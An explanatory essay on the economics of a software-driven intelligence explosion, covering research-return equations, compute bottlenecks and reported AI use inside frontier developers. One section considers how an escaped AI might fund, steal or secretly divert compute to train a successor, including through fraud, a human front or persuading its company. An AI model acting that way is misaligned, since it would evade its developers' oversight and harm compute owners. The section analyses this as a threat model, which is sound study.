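The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how researchers raise productivity across an economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as:

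dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology. It has no natural unit, but many researchers measure it by efficiency, so that A doubles when better methods reach the same performance with half the computation. dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, counted in researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

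The exponent β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. AI researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If R stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β whenever A doubles. Suppose β = 1 and a company's human researchers take 12 months to double A. If the company hires nobody, the next doubling takes 24 months and the one after that takes 48. With λ = 1, the company would have to double its research staff every year to keep A doubling every year.

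With full automation, the company no longer has to hire. It runs its AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, so a method that halves the computation each one needs lets it run twice as many. R is then proportional to A^η, where η is the number of times the workforce doubles when A doubles once. Putting A^η in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λη−β). Growth speeds up as A rises if λη is larger than β, or in other words if

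r = λη/β > 1

This ratio, the returns to research effort (r), is the number of times the automated workforce doubles when the total research to date doubles. At r = 1.4, for example, doubling the total multiplies the workforce by about 2.6, which more than makes up for the harder problems. At r = 0.7, it multiplies the workforce by only about 1.6, and progress slows.

The table shows how much this matters when β and η are both 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, or about 0.76 times as long when r = 1.4 and 1.23 times as long when r = 0.7.

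| Months needed for | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 9.1 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third doubling | 6.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.0 | 12 | 78 |
| All ten doublings | 46 | 120 | 363 |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. That takes just under four years at r = 1.4 and about thirty years at r = 0.7.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. With β = η = 1, an r of 1.4 requires λ to be 1.4 as well, so doubling the number of researchers would have to make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of people or AIs. An r of 1.4 can also come from the more plausible values λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and all ten doublings take about 70 months instead of 46.

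The loop also requires the developer to keep giving research some of the chips that efficiency gains free up. If a developer kept the number of AI researchers fixed and used every efficiency gain to serve more customers, η would be zero and the loop would stop. A developer that always gives a tenth of its chips to AI researchers will progress more slowly than one that gives half, but r is the same for both, because a constant share does not change how the workforce grows with A.

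### Why the model must fail before infinity

At r = 1.4, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 50 months. No real process can do that, so the model must fail before then. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches the limits of computation and physics, but nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Even a temporary acceleration could be large. If r stayed at 1.4 for only five doublings, A would grow 32-fold in about 37 months, compared with 60 months at a steady pace.

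The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, illustrate the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Infinitely many copies of Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a more realistic version, in which the current level of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add, but it is harder to fit to data.

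The time between model generations also matters, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines its effect theoretically. If a new model takes three months to train, doublings can come faster than every three months only if each new model brings more than one doubling.

Economists have tested the equation on industries where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. Switching to AI researchers could bring an increase thousands of times larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the authors allow for ten times fewer or more. They assume that AI systems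 as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models, and this assumption could easily be wrong.

Suppose a company with 5,000 human researchers switched to 20 million AI researchers of equal ability. R would rise 4,000-fold. With λ = 1.4, progress would immediately become about 110,000 times faster, which is absurd. With λ = 0.5, it would become 63 times faster, which is less extreme but still astonishing. Nobody has measured λ for an increase in R anywhere near this large, so the equation is a poor guide to the first months after full automation.

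### What past progress suggests about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software efficiency rose fourfold while effort doubled, r would be 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) made this kind of comparison in different areas of software and put r between 1 and 4, according to Tadepalli's survey of published estimates.

Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. They found 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

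A count of language-model papers leaves out work in other fields that helped language models. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around the layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. But adding every vision paper would include a great deal of research that never helped language models. Ho and Whitfill's measure of progress is also weak, because they had an average growth rate for each field rather than a record of how efficiency changed over time.

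Progress in computer chess is much better documented, because chess programs have had ratings for decades. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated r for chess at 0.83, which Tadepalli converts to a range of 0.53 to 1.12. The central estimate is below 1 in the field with the best data on progress, which should lower confidence in the higher figures, though chess programs may not be a good guide to language models.

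Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. But OpenAI also used ideas from universities, where research inputs probably grew more slowly. Including those inputs would lower the growth in total research input for the same progress, and so raise r.

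Chan, Winter and colleagues give more reasons why the true value of r could differ from these estimates. Past software gains came while companies were rapidly buying chips, and some of those gains depend on scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than these estimates. But r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, and because a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

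Most estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run finished models (inference). Training a model with less compute doesn't automatically reduce the compute needed to run it. The company could use the saved compute to train a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that would be equivalent to.

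Despite these doubts, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate what the published figures would imply if they were right. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with η = 1. Each doubling of A would then take about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the estimated time in which better software alone currently doubles training efficiency. Progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months.

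The calculation helps show how soon a large acceleration could follow, but the 17-month figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio between λ and β is more reliable than either number. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases the time from 17 months to about 32. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it omits any jump when millions of AI researchers first begin work. Including that jump would shorten the time, perhaps by a lot.

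We can't tell from these estimates whether the true value is above or below 1, but they are evidence against the idea that diminishing returns must stop an acceleration. Ideas in AI have been getting harder to find, but perhaps not fast enough to offset the growth of a workforce that expands with every improvement.

### When some research still needs people

All of these estimates are for a company that has handed all of its research to AI. Suppose instead that AI can do only 90 days' worth of a project that would take people 100 days. If AI does its part ten times faster than people, the project takes 19 days (nine for AI and ten for people). If AI works a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. People still need their ten days however fast AI becomes, so the project can't speed up more than tenfold, which is the limit in Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks.

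Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a computer program gains when they speed up part of it. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, a company can often use more of one kind to make up for a shortage of another. If it has too few people with the judgement to pick promising ideas, it might have AI systems test many more ideas and see which ones work.

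The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. At σ = 0 it can't, and the inputs must grow together, like drivers and lorries. If σ is below 1, adding only one input eventually stops helping. At exactly 1, adding only one input always helps, but by less and less.

Ho and Whitfill use the case of σ = 1, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, to ask what would happen if AI supplied more research labour while the chips for experiments stayed fixed. They give labour a weight of one-third and compute two-thirds, based on how OpenAI divided its research spending. Research output is then proportional to the cube root of labour, so eight times as much labour only doubles it. The one-third weight also divides every estimate of r by three. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of their estimates remains above 1.

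If σ is a little lower, there is a hard limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, which is still an enormous acceleration.

The same reasoning applies to tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli derives the most research a company could produce with unlimited AI labour on every task that AI can handle:

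maximum research = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If α is 90% and σ is 0, the maximum is ten times what the people could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 it is 100 times, and at σ = 0.61 it is about 370 times. A bottleneck that looks severe under Amdahl's law may therefore allow a very large speed-up, depending on σ, which nobody has measured directly.

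### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, objects to counting all researchers in a single number. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, and enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

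An example shows why both matter. A company has 100 human researchers and uses AI for every task AI can do. The table shows the company's total research capacity, measured in human researchers, if σ is 0.5.

| AI labour, in human researchers | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 5,300 | 9,100 |
| 90,000 | 9,200 | 84,000 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

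If a company has AI labour equal to 900 people, teaching its AI to do more of the tasks does not raise research capacity, because the company already uses all the labour it has. With AI labour equal to 90,000 people, the same change raises capacity ninefold. However, a company whose AI can do only 90% of tasks gains little from increasing its AI labour beyond the equivalent of 90,000 people.

Tadepalli turns this into two conditions for a software-driven intelligence explosion:

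efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition uses the same r as before. In the capability condition, μ measures how quickly better technology shrinks the share of tasks that need people. At μ = 1, doubling A halves that share. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Full automation isn't necessary, because the share of human tasks can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

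Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of compute, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at frontier developers have grown about 2.4-fold. These rates imply efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two needed to keep up the pace.

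He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He credits just under half of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, a source of growth that would end if the stock of chips were fixed. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If people had to do 10% of the research before a doubling, they would have to do only 4% after it.

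On these figures the capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, although people usually worry about the tasks AI cannot do. A model that can do every research task still adds little if the company can afford to run only a few copies.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in 7%.

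He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It mostly reflects an efficiency estimate very close to 1. If efficiency returns were just 7% lower than his central estimate, there would be no explosion on his central figures. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The efficiency estimate combines four sources that give very different results. Half its weight comes from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science with openly available models. Adjusted for better hardware, that cost fell about 3.2-fold a year, which alone would put the efficiency returns at about 1.36. Another source attributes most of the efficiency gains in language models from 2012 to 2023 to changes that work better at larger scale. Excluding those changes leaves only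 a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period, and the returns would be about 0.1 if based on this source alone. The periods also don't match, since the cost data begin in 2024 and the staff data in late 2022.

The capability estimate looks safer, but it rests on very few long tasks. Tadepalli used 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours to estimate how research time is spread across tasks of different lengths. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. Using his lowest figure for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4, as would setting σ to zero. Making both changes would reduce them to about 0.5, which is below 1.

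No direct estimate of σ exists for this purpose. Tadepalli takes his central value of 0.61 from the research group Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and varies σ between 0 and 0.83 in the simulations.

He leaves out several things that could change the answer. His model does not include the compute needed for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles. It also does not include an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, because he treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. And because some tasks in his model always need people, it cannot cover what would happen after full automation.

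Tadepalli also assumes that people's share of the work keeps shrinking as the technology improves. A developer could instead reserve some tasks, say 1%, for its staff. With σ = 0.61, the formula for maximum research then gives about 130,000 times what the staff could do alone, so the rule would hardly slow the company down. With σ = 0, the maximum is 100 times. If people keep only some of the coding, σ = 0.61 may be reasonable, because AI can make up for a little missing code in other ways. It is much less reasonable if people keep the decision to start a training run, since no amount of extra research can replace an approval.

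### Feedback through chips and money

Several feedback loops could also accelerate progress together, even if each is too weak to do so alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to add them up. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software directly speeds up software research by 0.8%. On its own, this loop would fade, because the speedup is smaller than the improvement that caused it. But if better software also helps engineers design better chips, and those chips speed up software research by another 0.3%, the total speedup is 1.1% and progress accelerates.

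Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply this principle to a model of a whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. They find that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition.

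The result is harder to reach than the 5% suggests, because the simulation also assumes that AI has taken over all software research. Its feedback loops also run through chip factories and investment, so the developer depends on many other companies to keep them going. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that there is still little data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

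Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the current strength of the feedback. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They calculate that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive, but it would need to become about four times as productive.

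Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the 9% figure has been rising, so the gap may be closing. They also warn that AI could get much better at improving its own algorithms without getting much better at most other work. A company's research might then accelerate rapidly while its product improved far more slowly.

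## Compute for experiments and training runs

Tadepalli's two conditions concern only the compute that runs AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the developer needs chips to train the successor.

### One stock of chips, four uses

A frontier developer divides its compute among running experiments, training models, operating AI systems that do research, and serving customers. The last two are both inference, so a chip that serves customers in the afternoon can run an AI researcher at night.

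AI companies have spent most of their compute money on research and development (R&D) in the cases where outsiders can estimate the split. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, out of a reported $6.8 billion for all its cloud compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Only a small part of R&D compute goes to the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million on these final runs in 2024, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs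 probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

The latest published split of R&D compute comes from Anthropic. In the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven R&D used about 12% of the company's R&D compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) called for more openness about compute.

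A developer can at first increase its AI workforce by moving chips from other work, with little loss to that work. Suppose it uses 10% of its R&D chips to run AI researchers and 90% for everything else. Doubling the researchers takes a ninth of the chips used for other work. The next doubling takes a quarter of what remains, and the third takes two-thirds of what remains after that. Another doubling would require more efficient models or more chips.

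### Two estimates of σ

How much a shortage of chips for experiments matters depends on σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of four developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

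They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company then uses twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over these years, and compute per employee rose by even more. The estimate was 2.58, which means labour readily replaces compute.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models. The input is now the number of such experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

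A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both results. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages double, frontier training runs grow a hundredfold, and a company shifts its budget from staff to compute. Compute is now 20 times cheaper relative to labour. But a full-scale experiment needs a hundred times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to labour. If the relevant input is raw compute, the company has shifted spending towards an input that became cheaper, as it would if compute could replace staff. If the relevant input is full-scale experiments, it has shifted spending towards one that became more expensive, as it would if its staff could do little without them.

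The data are too weak to settle which equation is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, though the two sources may define training differently. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, neither estimate of σ is affected. If the true ratio changed over time, both are affected, and the second is more vulnerable because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's very close fit is poor evidence that it is right. However, adding training compute to the first equation changed the estimate of σ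 more than it should have if that equation were correct.

The difference between the estimates has large consequences. Suppose research labour rises tenfold, compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight. Measuring both inputs relative to their starting levels, and leaving aside the special cases σ = 0 and σ = 1, research output is:

output = (½ · compute^ρ + ½ · labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

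At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its starting level. The table gives results for other values of σ.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, progress can accelerate without end only if ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. They think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off such an acceleration by themselves. A σ below 1 still allows a lasting increase in research speed. At σ = 0.5, for example, a company with enough AI researchers would do research almost twice as fast.

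### Do ideas need testing near full scale?

AI researchers can run a great many experiments on the chips a company already has, as long as small experiments are enough. But if ideas need tests close to full scale, most of those researchers will be waiting for chips.

More efficient algorithms do not remove this second problem. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the final run. The company will probably use the freed compute to train a better model, and an experiment at a tenth of that model's scale will take as many chips as before.

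Better extrapolation from small experiments would let AI researchers run more tests on the same chips. If a result from an experiment a thousandth of full size reliably carries over, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu include the size of experiments relative to full-scale runs but treat it as constant, so it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. Researchers might find ways to use smaller experiments, though. If they learned to rely on experiments a ten-thousandth of full size, they could run ten times as many tests on the same chips. They can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully.

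Researchers extrapolate by training a series of small models, plotting their errors against the compute used, and extending the curve. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already make predictions from very small scales. Anthropic has a team for this called Science of Scaling. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, describes its job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

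Some improvements are hard to judge from small runs because their value depends on scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the transformer as an example, citing Gundlach and colleagues (2025). Suppose a new design saves 5% of the compute in a small run and 90% in a frontier run. A team that tests it at one small size may well drop it, but if the team tests it at three small sizes, it may see the saving grow and keep the design. Small tests can therefore find a scale-dependent gain if the gain starts to grow at small sizes, but they will miss one that appears only near full size.

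Developers evidently do not fully trust small tests, because they also do "derisking runs", experimental runs that prepare for a final one. But the compute needed to develop new methods may be growing more slowly than the compute used to train frontier models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with openly available weights. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. If every idea had to be tested at a fixed fraction of frontier scale, the two growth rates should be similar. The comparison is rough, since a company's total capacity can grow faster than its training runs, and companies that publish less may rely on innovations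 that took more compute to develop.

Some improvements hardly need a large test. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%. When new code does the same arithmetic faster, engineers can check it on a few chips.

The truth is probably between the two specifications and may differ by kind of idea. AI researchers could greatly speed up coding, small tests and sorting ideas. The few ideas that need a large test would still have to wait for chips, and those ideas may include some of the most valuable, such as a replacement for the transformer.

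### Training runs that take months

Once a developer has chosen a design, it still has to train the model, which can take three months or more at the frontier. Chan, Winter and colleagues take this figure from Emberson and Edelman (2025), who expect frontier runs to stop getting longer by around 2027.

A developer can shorten a run by giving it more chips, but those chips then can't be used for experiments. It can also do less training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to scale up GPT-5's post-training further because that would have taken more time when it was under pressure from competitors. A third option is to skip the long pretraining run and keep improving one base model through post-training.

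Faster progress would make long training runs less attractive. If software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, methods improve about 1.6-fold during a three-month run. If progress were ten times faster, they would improve about a hundredfold. A developer that waited until the end of those three months could then match the three-month run in about a day on the same chips. A one-week run uses a thirteenth of the computing time of a three-month run, so it would produce the better model if its methods were more than 13 times as efficient.

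The length of today's training runs is therefore a weaker limit than it seems. It could delay the start of an acceleration by months, because the first much better AI researchers have to come from a run like today's. Later runs could be shorter, down to some minimum. For example, an agent that learns from day-long tasks needs at least a day for each round of attempts, unless the model becomes faster.

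### Could an AI pay for its own successor?

So far a company has supplied the chips, but an AI that had escaped its developer, or never had one, would have to find chips itself.

OpenAI spent $500 million on final training runs in 2024, which gives a rough idea of the cost. Denain and Wu assume that renting a chip of the same generation as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2.00, $500 million would rent about 116,000 H100s for 90 days. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), these chips would draw roughly 170 megawatts. The $500 million covers several models but excludes the other $4.5 billion of R&D compute that OpenAI used that year. Budgets have grown since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July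 to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

With $1 million, from honest work or fraud, an AI could rent about 230 H100s for 90 days. If it doubled its money every three months, it would have about $500 million after 27 months. That is sixteenfold growth a year, faster than Anthropic's revenue, which grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But the cost of a frontier run would also rise. If that cost tripled each year, roughly as OpenAI's compute spending has, the AI would need about three years and nine months to afford one, and by then the run would cost about $30 billion. An AI with that much money would be running one of the world's larger businesses, which would be hard to hide.

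Developers also rely on credit and long contracts. By late 2026 Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers plan projects that cost far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise themselves. Suppliers and lenders accept such commitments because they can inspect and sue the company that makes them. An AI without a company would need a human or corporate front, and would probably have to rent compute at short notice. Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and named this as a main cause of its operating loss.

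An AI could avoid paying for compute by stealing it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are many other owners to steal from. But any owner who lost control of 116,000 chips for three months would notice. An AI could take fewer chips from each of many owners, but chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is much slower between distant sites than inside one data centre.

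A developer can still train a good model on a smaller budget. MiniMax spent about $32 million on the final runs for the models it released in 2025. But MiniMax could learn from stronger models, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. A developer trying to train a model smarter than today's best would have no stronger model to learn from.

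An escaped copy of the best existing model would be in a better position because its weights would already contain the results of an expensive pretraining run. It could try to improve them through post-training on a few thousand rented chips, which is the most plausible way for a lone AI to make something slightly better than itself. It might also discover a far more efficient training method. A hundredfold saving would reduce the cost of a $500 million run to $5 million. But its former developer would probably discover the method first, because the escaped copy could run very few experiments, while the developer would have many copies of the same model and hundreds of times as many chips.

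An AI that wanted a successor might therefore do better to stay inside the company. If Anthropic still devoted about 60% of its compute spending to R&D in the third quarter of 2026, as it did in 2025, and AI-driven work still took 12% of that, then AI-driven work used about $700 million of compute in those three months. Even if the R&D share had fallen to 30%, it would have used about $350 million. Many projects share that compute, so the AI would have to divert some of it secretly or persuade the company that the successor was the company's own idea.

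This makes the self-sufficient machine of the classic argument hard to believe at present prices. Before training a successor, it would have to build something much like a company, with income, suppliers and credit, or use an existing one. A lone AI could still do serious harm without training a successor. Very large efficiency gains could also weaken this conclusion, because far more people and AIs could afford a $5 million training run than a $500 million one.

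### The slower loop through chips

More chips would ease every shortage described above. A developer can get some without waiting for new ones to be made, by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But it already used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so acquiring every AI chip then in operation would have increased its compute only seven- to tenfold.

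Further growth depends on new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If the trend lasts, new hardware will increase the supply of AI researchers faster than the supply of compute for their experiments. If σ is near 0, progress would then depend on the slower-growing supply, compute for experiments.

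AI can help design better chips, and Google DeepMind's AlphaChip already does some of this work. But each round of the hardware loop is slow because the chips must also be manufactured and data centres built for them. If design took one year and these later stages took three, a round would still take three years even if AI made design instant. Epoch AI also assumes a delay of six weeks to six months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use.

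To speed up the rest, AI would have to improve factories, construction and power supply. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that it could do this partly by advancing robotics, and that robots could eventually automate chip production. People would still have to build and install the first of those robots.

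## What AI systems do inside the companies that build them

People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the research goals, but in 2026 AI took over much of the work of reaching them. Both companies published figures on this, though most measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time, so estimating how much more research the companies get done requires further assumptions.

### Writing code

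Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Company leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic uses 2021–2024 or 2021–2025 as the baseline. Using 2021–2024 makes little difference, because daily output per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024. But output began to climb in 2025, so eight times the 2021–2025 average would be a somewhat larger rise.

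Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude grades the work, and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The rate also depends on what people ask for, so it can rise if they learn which tasks to avoid.

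Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of research labour would be misleading, because Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

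### Running experiments and training jobs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its research staff used coding agents up to August. For every workday of human labour, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

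An agent can get much more or much less done in an hour than a person can. It may take minutes to write a program that would take an engineer all day, or spend hours on an approach that was never going to work. The 3.1 figure is good evidence that staff rely heavily on agents, but it doesn't show how much research the agents produce.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs and tests. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Counting output in tokens understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

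Some of the best evidence that agents help with running experiments is that researchers ask each other for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. At Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken staff two or three days.

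Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut training time by only 1%, but a direct gain in training is easier to interpret than the amount of code or number of tokens.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was also higher in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute had grown a lot over the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

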